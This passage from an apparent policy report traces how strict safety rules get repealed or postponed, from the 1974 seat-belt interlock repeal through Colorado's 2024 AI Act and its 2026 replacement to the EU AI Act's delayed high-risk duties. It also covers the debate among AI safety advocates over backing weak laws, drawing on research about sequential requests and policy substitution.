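In 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the interlock requirement. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributes the margin to the "volume and vehemence" of letters from voters. The amendment would also have prevented the government from requiring airbags, although few members seemed to realise this during the debate. The Senate's version of the bill mentioned neither device.

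The law that emerged on 27 October 1974, about fourteen months after the interlock rule took effect, left NHTSA with less power than it had before the rule in three ways:

- The agency could not require an interlock, or accept one as a way to meet a standard.
- The same ban covered any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. The minute-long buzzer of 1972 therefore became illegal as a requirement, although it had not caused the revolt.
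- If carmakers could satisfy a standard with something other than belts, such as airbags, the agency had to submit it to Congress, and the two chambers could veto it without the president's signature. This lasted until the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

The law also exempted interlocks and buzzers from the federal ban on disabling safety equipment, so a dealer could lawfully disconnect them.

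NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In 1976 it tested this reminder on rental cars leaving Phoenix airport. Lap and shoulder belt use was 12.8 percent among drivers with no reminder and 13.1 percent among those with the new one. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but the standard stayed in force for decades.

### The cost of the eight-second limit

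In 1998 NHTSA received a petition to require better reminders, which it refused the next year because it had no authority to require a longer sound. The 1974 law did not stop carmakers from adding one themselves, and Ford was the first to do so in the United States, in some of its 2000 models. Ford's chime started again after about a minute if the driver was still unbelted, and repeated for up to five minutes.

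The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, tested people who wear belts only some of the time and found that a persistent chime worked about as well as an interlock that kept the car below 15 miles per hour. It found that an audible reminder of at least 90 seconds raised belt use by around 30 percent and estimated that such reminders would save almost 1,600 lives a year if every vehicle had one.

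That figure allows a rough estimate of how many lives would have been saved without the limit. If NHTSA had granted the 1998 petition and required persistent reminders in new cars from late 2002, two-thirds of cars would have had the reminder by late 2012, assuming Americans replaced one-fifteenth of their cars each year. The average share over the decade would have been one-third. One-third of 1,600 lives a year for ten years is about 5,300 lives.

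The estimate could be too high, because Ford and others were adding reminders anyway. It could also be too low, because fewer people wore belts in those years than when IIHS made its calculation, so a reminder could have led more people to buckle up. It also leaves out the years before 1998, when a longer reminder might have saved more lives. But the minute-long buzzer of 1972 had hardly any effect in privately owned cars, and NHTSA might not have found a better design for some time.

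Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012 but kept the ban on requiring interlocks (U.S. Code, *Nonuse of safety belts*, 2013). NHTSA did not issue a new rule until January 2025. It requires a chime of at least 30 seconds when an unbelted driver or front passenger starts a trip, and a continuous chime once the car reaches about 6 miles per hour. Carmakers were to comply by September 2026, but in April of that year NHTSA (2026) amended the rule after industry petitions and gave them two more years. If the new date holds, the first federal requirement for another long warning will take effect almost 54 years after the ban on the long buzzer.

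Some safety advocates blame memories of the interlock for the agency's caution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ding! Ding! Ding! The long, strange fight over your car’s seat-belt chime* (2026). Slow rulemaking and industry objections could explain much of the delay since 2012 even without those memories. Carmakers moved faster when IIHS began to rate their reminders, starting with 2021 models. The share of vehicles earning the top rating rose from under 20 percent to 71 percent in five years. David Kidd, who developed the ratings, said the institute wanted a chime annoying enough to make people buckle up but not so annoying that they would write to Congress.

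### The airbag rule and the State Farm decision

Passive restraints survived the 1974 law, but successive transportation secretaries kept changing the deadline.

| Year | Decision | Deadline for passive protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | NHTSA issues the requirement | August 1975 |
| 1975 | NHTSA delays it | August 1976 |
| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends it, expecting public resistance | None |
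| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams restores it | Model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | NHTSA rescinds it under Secretary Andrew Lewis | None |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole restores it, with a way out | Model years 1987 to 1990 |

The ban on interlocks weakened the 1977 version of the rule. In April 1974 NHTSA had let carmakers put an ordinary latch on automatic belts if an interlock and buzzer discouraged people from leaving them unlatched. When Congress banned those devices six months later, the agency dropped the condition but kept the latch. An owner could then unfasten an automatic belt once and never use it again.

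In 1977 this seemed a minor problem, because NHTSA expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, mostly the kind that owners could easily detach. The agency, now under President Reagan, rescinded the rule, arguing that it would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives. It also feared that the public would see the rule as ineffective and turn against later safety measures.

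State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of other insurers sued. Insurers pay for injuries in crashes, so they had far more at stake than an individual driver. Insurers had defended airbags before. After the House vote in 1974, another insurer, Allstate, bought full-page newspaper ads asking Congress to make airbags mandatory.

In June 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had not justified the repeal. If detachable automatic belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, but the agency had not considered this. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, while a driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip. In 1980 Chevrolet Chevettes, which had no interlock, drivers used automatic belts 70 percent of the time and ordinary belts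 31 percent. NHTSA replied that buyers of automatic belts were not typical.

White's opinion established that an agency must meet the same legal test to revoke a safety standard as to issue one. The agency must give a "reasoned analysis" for the change, a heavier duty than it has when it declines to make a rule in the first place. A rule in force therefore has some legal protection that a proposal lacks.

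The protection is limited, because the court did not order NHTSA to require airbags and the agency could have repealed the rule again with better reasons. White also accepted that NHTSA could suspend the requirement while it studied the matter. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for four of the nine justices that the election of a new president was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider its rules, within the limits set by Congress. Congress does not have to give reasons, and it had given NHTSA no chance to defend the interlock in court. If the FRONTIER Act passed, *State Farm* would make it harder for a later Under Secretary to abandon the detailed rules, but it would not stop Congress from repealing the Act.

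### Belt laws and the airbag mandate

Dole's 1984 rule phased in a requirement for passive restraints, which would be cancelled if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers a reason to support strict rules for drivers, and they set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to campaign for belt laws in state capitals. No state had such a law before 1984, but 42 had one by 1992.

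The states did not meet Dole's condition in time, so the passive restraint rule stayed in force. Carmakers first complied mainly by installing automatic belts, which proved awkward and unreliable, and then moved to airbags. In December 1991 Congress required airbags.

Observed belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992. NHTSA later estimated that each percentage point of belt use saves about 250 lives a year, so the 48-point increase would have saved about 12,000 a year. Causes other than belt laws may explain some of the increase, but the Transportation Research Board counts the laws among the most effective measures ever tried.

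State seat-belt laws also required people to wear belts, but they lasted. They were probably easier to tolerate because drivers could usually break them without being fined. In most states the police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for some other offence. Carmakers also supported belt laws, whereas the interlock had few supporters because insurers and NHTSA both preferred airbags.

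### Whether the interlock set car safety back

Someone who thinks strict rules are worth the risk could point out that regulators had adopted the interlock only as a stopgap, and that they eventually got the compulsory airbags they wanted despite its failure. The interlock's failure may even have made airbags more attractive. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over interlocks or laws requiring them to wear belts.

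But the pressure that produced airbags came from the passive restraint requirement, which NHTSA proposed in 1969, before it adopted the interlock. The insurers' lawsuit and Dole's bargain kept that pressure up. The interlock let carmakers put off airbags for two years, and the backlash then made the airbag rule easier to attack. Coleman may have had the interlock in mind when he predicted public resistance in 1976. In 1981, NHTSA cited the interlock experience as a reason not to require belts that owners could not detach.

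The interlock probably set back car safety, though by less than the 15 years between the first deadline for passive restraints and the last. Airbags were expensive, carmakers disputed that they were reliable, and a new administration might have delayed them anyway. The harm to seat-belt reminders is clearer, because NHTSA cited the 1974 law when it refused to improve them.

Congress reacted so harshly partly because the interlock annoyed millions of voters every time they started their cars, not just because it was strict. An airbag requirement cost carmakers far more than an interlock did, but drivers hardly notice an airbag unless they crash. Colorado and the European Union withdrew or postponed some strict AI duties before they applied, so those duties have never inconvenienced the public in this way.

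Most users of an AI model would never notice a yearly audit of its developer, but they would notice at once if the Secretary of Commerce suspended a popular model under the FRONTIER Act. If many of them thought the suspension unnecessary, Congress might take away the power to suspend any model, including a more dangerous one later.

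## The Colorado and EU AI Acts: strict duties withdrawn or postponed

Congress repealed the interlock after drivers had lived with it for about a year. Colorado repealed the main duties of its AI Act before any company had to comply with them, and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems six days before the first of them would have applied. These rules were mainly meant to protect individuals from unfair or faulty decisions, while frontier AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes. But both cases show that strict AI duties can be repealed or postponed even if the public never has a chance to resent them.

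### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Software that ranks job applicants might, for example, favour younger people because it learned from the records of a company that had mostly hired them. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the law would apply whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

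The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that build or use the AI systems it covered to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Companies that use the systems also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. If a decision went against someone, the company had to explain the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and allow an appeal.

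"Reasonable care" is a flexible standard, so a company could not be sure in advance what would satisfy a court. The law reduced this uncertainty by having courts presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had completed the required steps. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considered its enforcement provisions very weak and its exemption for small businesses much too broad, but thought the law was as good as he could hope for.

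The bill passed the legislature in four weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Senate received it on 10 April and passed it 23 to 11 on 3 May. The House passed it 41 to 22 on 8 May, the last day of the session, and the Senate approved the House's changes 28 to 7 the same day. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that legislators had rushed the bill and given industry little opportunity to test it.

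### The governor's reservations

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations". He urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He also asked industry leaders to use that time to "fine tune the provisions", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported.

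The law would not apply until February 2026, more than 20 months later, and Polis had told reporters that the delay was why he felt comfortable with it. Connecticut's legislature had considered the bill that influenced Colorado's law, but that bill failed, reportedly because the state's Democratic governor threatened a veto.

Polis had in effect invited the law's opponents to keep lobbying. A week later, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a joint letter from organisations representing thousands of companies, thanked him for sharing their worries. It complained that legislators had left most of the industry's objections unaddressed.

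On 13 June, less than a month after the signing, the State of Colorado (2024) published a letter promising to revise the law. It came from Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce the law, and Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor in the Senate. They planned to weaken the law by narrowing its definition of AI, treating small companies that use other companies' software more lightly, replacing advance disclosure with investigations after the fact, and reinterpreting the right of appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general. They were also open to delaying the law.

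### The lawsuit and the replacement

In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the AI Act's start date to 30 June 2026 without changing its duties, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated). In 2026 xAI sued in federal court to block the law, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side.

The attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to postpone enforcement beyond the June date, and the court agreed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The order, which Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) dates to 27 April, barred the attorney general from acting on any violation until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. It also covered any law that replaced the original one that session.

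The replacement, SB 26-189, was under deliberation by 1 May and passed on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an "overwhelming majority" in both chambers supported it. Polis signed it on 14 May, almost exactly two years after he signed the original. The sponsors in 2024 were all Democrats, but seven Republican senators were among the sponsors of the replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) also notes its broad support in both parties.

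The xAI lawsuit probably affected when Colorado scaled back its law more than whether it did. The state's leaders had already promised in June 2024 to narrow the law, long before xAI sued. If anything, the court order made the June 2026 deadline less urgent. Federal pressure may still have weakened the position of legislators who wanted to keep more of the original law.

The table compares the two laws, using their texts and the official summary. The newer law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

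| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Companies that build or use the systems | None |
| Risk management programme | Companies that use the systems | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after substantial changes | None |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Documents from developer to user | Uses, limits, training data, tests for bias | Uses, limits, training data, instructions for human review |
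| Notice before a decision | To the person affected | To the person affected, or by a prominent public notice or link |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, types and sources of data | The decision and the AI's role within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
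| Start | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The legislature removed the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination and kept most of the duties to tell people what happened to them. Suppose hiring software rejects 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 450 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. Under the new law, all 750 should receive an explanation and can ask for a person to reconsider. A yearly impact assessment might have revealed that the software rejected older applicants more often, but none of these explanations would. Discrimination is still illegal under other Colorado laws, but a victim has to suspect it before suing.

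The new law is more demanding in a few ways. The person who reviews a decision must have training and the authority to overturn it, and must not default to the system's output. A company cannot use a contract to make a supplier or customer pay for the company's own discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026), penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix the problem first.

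Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish duties to inform the government from rights that an affected person can invoke. Colorado dropped duties to inform the government, such as reports to the attorney general, and kept several rights. US federal agencies' rules on their own AI changed in the opposite way, keeping the lists of systems but dropping the duty to notify people. The milder parts of a law that survive can therefore include rights that ordinary people can use, as well as paperwork for officials.

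### What the European Union postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring or credit decisions and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must manage the systems' risks, document how they work, allow for human oversight, and check that the systems meet the law's requirements before selling them.

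The EU Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

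In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amendments to the AI Act. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records Parliament's position of 16 June 2026 and the member states' decision of 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), just before the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August.

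The next table shows how the amendments affected each set of duties. It is based on the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and on the start dates in the original Act.

| Duty | Original start | Months after the Act entered into force | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful practices | February 2025 | 6 | Kept, with two bans added |
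| Teaching staff about AI | February 2025 | 6 | Weakened |
| General-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 12 | Kept |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI content | August 2026 | 24 | Kept, with four more months to mark the output of systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 24 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 36 | Postponed to August 2028 |

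The delay also widened an exemption for existing systems. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 can now qualify, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from its first sale. The US chemicals law of 1976 spared existing products in a similar way.

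The duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum under California's SB 53. The European model rules are thus fairly strict and, so far, durable, but it is too early to say how firmly the Commission will enforce them.

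### Why the rules for models survived

When the Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, the model rules had applied for more than three months, and developers had hired staff and written documents to comply with them. The high-risk rules did not yet apply. This suggests that duties are less likely to be withdrawn or postponed once companies have started to comply, but the two sets of rules differed in other ways too.

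The amending law's preamble attributes the postponement to missing standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but a company needs a technical standard to know which tests to run and what results are good enough. The EU's standards bodies were late, many member states had not set up their enforcement authorities, and the Commission had not published adequate guidance to use in place of the standards.

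Developers of general-purpose models had a Code of Practice to follow. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers can use the code to show how they comply, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The model rules also had a single enforcer, the Commission's AI Office, so they did not depend on 27 national governments.

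The duties to disclose and mark AI content help to separate these explanations. They were due to take effect on the same day as the first high-risk duties, after the same two-year wait, and were not yet binding when the Commission proposed its changes, but they survived almost intact. The law firm COBALT (2026) notes that companies had Commission guidelines and a voluntary code on marking AI content to help them. A long wait was therefore not enough to cause a postponement. The high-risk duties were probably more vulnerable because they were also more demanding and lacked standards.

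A rule that takes effect early can still be weakened, as the duty to teach staff about AI was. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the amendments require only that they take measures to support staff learning. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial guide with the same title as the amending law, overlooks this change when it says that nothing already in force was rolled back. The duty covered every company that supplied or used AI, including millions of small ones, and few people outside those companies had a reason to defend it.

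The same amending law also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, about four months after the law took effect, so a general turn against regulation does not explain the pattern either. Legislators were willing to act strictly and quickly where the victims were easy to identify, whereas the benefits of a risk assessment for hiring software are much less visible.

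The number of companies affected probably also mattered. Only a small group of mostly large developers train general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules affect software suppliers, manufacturers, employers and banks across Europe. The preamble stresses the burden on small and medium-sized companies, which politicians tend to find more sympathetic than large American AI developers. But the same argument applies to the disclosure duties, which stayed in place. Late standards therefore seem the best explanation for the postponement, because they gave opponents a practical objection that even supporters of the law found hard to answer.

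### How a long wait weakens a law

Companies can estimate a law's costs as soon as it passes, and they know from its start date how long they have to get it changed. People who would benefit from the law gain nothing until it takes effect. No rejected applicant in Colorado had yet received an explanation under the 2024 law, and no consultant had a steady income from the impact assessments it required.

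A long wait also discourages companies from preparing. Suppose a company needs four months and $300,000 to set up its impact assessments, and the law starts in 20 months. The company can wait 16 months before spending anything, and if the legislature repeals the law by then, the company saves $300,000. If many companies wait, more will be unready near the deadline, and they can truthfully tell legislators that they need more time. Each postponement then gives them another reason to wait. Australian companies had a similar reason not to invest when they expected Parliament to repeal the carbon price.

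The waiting period may nevertheless result from weak support. Polis doubted the 2024 law from the start and said he was comfortable signing it because of the wait. If its sponsors had demanded a start date three months after signature, he might have vetoed it, as Connecticut's governor reportedly threatened to do with that state's bill. The shorter wait would then have left Colorado with no law rather than a more durable one. Demanding rules also take longer to prepare for, so legislators tend to set longer waits for the rules that companies most want to stop.

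California's SB 53 could take effect about three months after Newsom signed it because its demands were modest. The Illinois audit requirement is more vulnerable to delay, because nearly 18 months will pass between the governor's signature and its start in January 2028. If auditing standards are late, Illinois could postpone the audits on the same grounds that the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

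Colorado's new law could face the same problem. The attorney general must write rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day companies must start to comply. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. If the rules are late, companies will have a reasonable case for another postponement. xAI also signalled in May that it would renew its request for an injunction.

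A law can reduce this risk by starting some duties early. Colorado could have required notices and human review from 2025 and left impact assessments until standards were ready. Applicants would then have begun to use the law, and companies would have had systems in place, before the harder duties began. Legislators can also set fixed start dates. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The adopted EU law uses fixed dates instead, so late standards do not automatically delay the duties, though they can still give legislators a reason to postpone them again.

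### Whether asking for more left more standing

Colorado's retreat looks like a smaller loss when the 2026 law is compared with what a modest bill could have won in 2024. From January 2027, Colorado will require private employers and landlords to disclose their use of AI, explain adverse decisions and offer human review, which few American states do. A legislator who had asked only for these requirements in 2024 might have had to bargain some of them away.

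The June 2024 letter is good evidence for this view, because the 2026 law kept rights that Governor Polis, Attorney General Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Rodriguez, had planned to take away. They wanted to drop advance disclosure, but the law still requires companies to notify people in advance. They wanted people to take appeals to the attorney general, but companies must still review their own decisions. They also wanted to shift the burden to developers, but ArentFox Schiff finds that the new law requires more of the companies that use AI systems.

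The 2024 law may have helped save those rights because it would have taken effect if legislators had done nothing. Companies that wanted to avoid its duty of care and yearly assessments needed a new law, which gave supporters of the remaining rights something to trade. James Coleman, the Senate president and a sponsor of the 2026 bill, called the bill "reasonable for businesses to comply with" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Colorado's case differs from experiments that test whether people agree more readily to a modest request after refusing a large one, because its legislators had already enacted the stricter law and had a deadline for replacing it. The court's freeze on enforcement reduced the pressure to pass a new law, but it came only two weeks before the final vote.

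However, Colorado's modest privacy law, which predates SB 24-205, already provided some of the same protection. It makes companies tell people how they use automated profiling in important decisions and lets people opt out of some of it. Federal law already required lenders to explain refusals, and those notices generally satisfy the 2026 act. The act also exempts most insurers and health care providers from its main duties. Employees and job applicants probably gained the most, because the privacy law defines consumers as people acting in their private lives.

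Asking for more also caused delay. If a bill limited to notice, explanation and review had passed in 2024 and taken effect in January 2025, Coloradans would have had those rights two years earlier. Polis's objection to a "complex compliance regime" suggests he might have accepted such a bill more readily. The strict law also attracted national opposition. President Trump cited it in his December 2025 executive order as an example of a harmful state AI law, and it became a convenient target for federal officials campaigning against state regulation in general.

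The strict law probably left job applicants with stronger rights than a modest bill would have in 2024, mainly because opponents had to negotiate before it took effect. But it failed at its original purpose of making companies find and prevent discrimination before it harmed people.

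## Whether a small measure weakens support for a large one

Colorado's legislators had already passed a strict law when they negotiated a milder one. Most AI safety advocates have less to bargain with, because the strict law they want has little chance of passing soon. They have to decide whether to support a mild bill in the meantime, and they disagree about whether doing so helps their larger aim.

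### The dispute among advocates

Michael Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), a forum essay, he argues that weak regulations are good and strong ones are much better. He is glad when a legislature passes a law like SB 53, but he would rather work on strong regulations because he doubts that weak ones can prevent extinction and thinks time may be short.

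Dickens values weak laws mainly for what they make possible later. A government that wanted to enforce a ban would first have to monitor developers to know who could build advanced AI. If companies had to publish safety tests and could not punish whistleblowers, the public would be more likely to hear about alarming behaviour. He expects less from laws that require safety frameworks. Most frontier developers already publish one, and requiring them to follow it may encourage them to promise little.

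The law professor Peter Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general, but he supports rules aimed at catastrophic risks. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he is puzzled by writers who say they want such rules but oppose the actual bills. As the title suggests, he would support the bill on offer.

Anton Leicht thought advocates had asked for binding rules too early. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that the failed campaign for SB 1047 had left an organised opposition that would be more effective next time. Rules against future dangers impose costs immediately but do little to improve anyone's life in the near term. Advocates also lost credibility after early briefings left some officials more worried about AI-designed pathogens than the evidence justified, and later studies found limited risk from the models of the time.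 Leicht would have used the initial attention to fund and protect government AI safety institutes, whose experts could recommend stricter rules once the risks were clearer.

Leicht's prediction about the opposition was only partly right. Industry helped weaken New York's bill, but it did not stop California from passing SB 53 or Illinois from requiring audits. Leicht also accepted that his argument is weaker if very dangerous AI could arrive without smaller accidents first. He wrote that someone who believed the first wave of attention was the only chance should have pushed harder.

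Other campaigners ask only for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, said in 2024 that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It argued that legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that smarter-than-human AI could kill everyone. On this view, a transparency bill achieves little, because a legislator can vote for it without believing that AI poses such a danger.

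Anthropic now stands between these positions. The regulator that its chief executive called for in June 2026 would amount to something close to licensing.

### Time, fatigue and a muddled message

Supporting a weak bill takes staff time. Suppose an organisation has ten policy staff who each work 220 days a year, or 2,200 days in total. A letter in support of a disclosure bill might take two of those days, while drafting the bill, finding sponsors and negotiating amendments could occupy half the staff for months. Dickens points out that public support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act did not displace any stronger bill, because none was competing with them.

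That is true of whole bills but not always of the clauses in them. In the summer of 2025, a version of SB 53 with audits was competing with a version without them. An organisation that promised to support the bill either way would have given legislators no reason to keep the audits. A federal bill with ceiling preemption also competes with every stricter state law, so endorsing one could mean losing far more than the time it takes to write the letter.

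The second possible cost is regulation fatigue, in which legislators lose interest in a subject after passing a weak law. This fatigue is one route to lock-in. Dickens looked for research on whether small changes lead to larger ones and found the results inconclusive.

Third, supporting both measures can muddle a group's message. If the group calls for a worldwide halt in March and praises a reporting law in April, some people may conclude that it was not serious about the halt. Dickens thinks the group would lose only a few people this way, since most can understand why someone who wants a strict law would also accept a weak one.

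### Small requests and large ones

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem for decades. In the "foot-in-the-door" technique, a person asks for a small favour and then a larger one. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, the first request is so large that almost everyone refuses, and a smaller one follows. *To comply or not comply*, a field experiment, used both. Researchers asked 30 people to answer 8 questions in a telephone survey and another 32 people to answer 50. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions.

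The best evidence Dickens found on the foot-in-the-door technique was a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, which combined fifteen years of experiments. The results were mixed, and in some studies the small request made people less likely to agree to the large one.

A year later, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found small effects for both techniques even under the best conditions. The correlation between receiving the first request and agreeing to the second was 0.17 for foot-in-the-door and 0.15 for door-in-the-face. If the two groups were the same size and half of all participants agreed to the second request, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that about 58 percent of those who had received a first request agreed, compared with 42 percent of those who had not. Both techniques worked only for requests that served a good cause.

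*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes the effect of a small request on a later, larger one to several psychological processes acting at once. Someone who has done a small favour may come to see herself as helpful and want to act consistently, but she may also feel pressured and resist. Similarly, a legislator who votes for a reporting law could come to see herself as a defender of AI safety, or could resent the advocates who ask for more the next year.

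In the best-known door-in-the-face experiment, from 1975, Robert Cialdini's team asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About 17 percent of those who heard only this request agreed, compared with half of those who had first refused to volunteer at a detention centre for two years. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people in Cologne and found a similar pattern. According to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, their analysis supported Cialdini's explanation that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

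People may agree to the smaller request without acting on it. In *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), Feeley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and what people said they would do. The correlation with what they did was 0.052, which was not statistically significant. The technique can also backfire. In three experiments with 710 participants, described in UT Austin's *Popular door in the face persuasion strategy can sometimes backfire* (2013), people who tended to think abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to accept a small request after refusing an extreme one.

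Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill, and signed SB 53, a mild one, a year later. Political bargaining is a more likely explanation than a feeling that he owed Scott Wiener a concession. Although the sequence resembles a door-in-the-face request, Dillard and colleagues found that the technique worked only when the second request came soon after the first.

These experiments also leave out the main reason to worry about regulation fatigue, which is that a disclosure law may seem to have dealt with the problem a stricter law would address. A trip to the zoo does not make volunteering at a detention centre unnecessary in this way.

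### A green nudge and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this kind of substitution in six experiments published in 2019. The strict policy was a $40 tax on each ton of carbon dioxide. The mild one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or costing them much. This one enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

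Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the earlier experiments, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later ones, everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the tax first and others on the nudge first. The table shows how many supported the tax, alone or with the nudge.

| Experiment | Participants compared | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also available, or nudge first |
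|---|---|---|---|
| Tax or both policies | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, stressing the tax's cost to consumers | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax with the green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax with a nudge to save for retirement | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the two decisions | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order, with graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
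| Order, repeated | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the average effect across the environmental experiments was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero. In the first test of order, the effect was large enough to turn a majority for the tax into a minority.

The nudge for retirement savings reduced support for a larger social security programme from 59 to 41 percent but left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. A cheap policy seems to have reduced support for a costly one only when both addressed the same problem.

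The effect also ran in only one direction. In the first test that varied the order, support for the nudge stayed at around 86 percent even when people considered the tax first. An advocate who starts with a strict proposal may therefore lose little support for a mild one, at least among people with no stake in the outcome.

Participants generally thought the nudge was at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, the researchers told one group that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. In this group, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who heard about the nudge first without this information. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support to 73 percent. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

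This is useful for groups that want to support a disclosure law without giving up on a stricter one. In a letter supporting the law, they can also say that it will not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The experiment suggests that saying so would reduce support for the mild law only slightly, and it would also make the group's message clearer. A bill's sponsor has more reason to exaggerate what the bill will achieve, and overselling a mild law could create the false sense of security that Newsom feared from SB 1047.

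### Radical and moderate groups

Groups that demand a halt may make groups that ask for transparency look reasonable, or they may make the whole movement look extreme. Sociologists call the more radical part of a movement its "radical flank".

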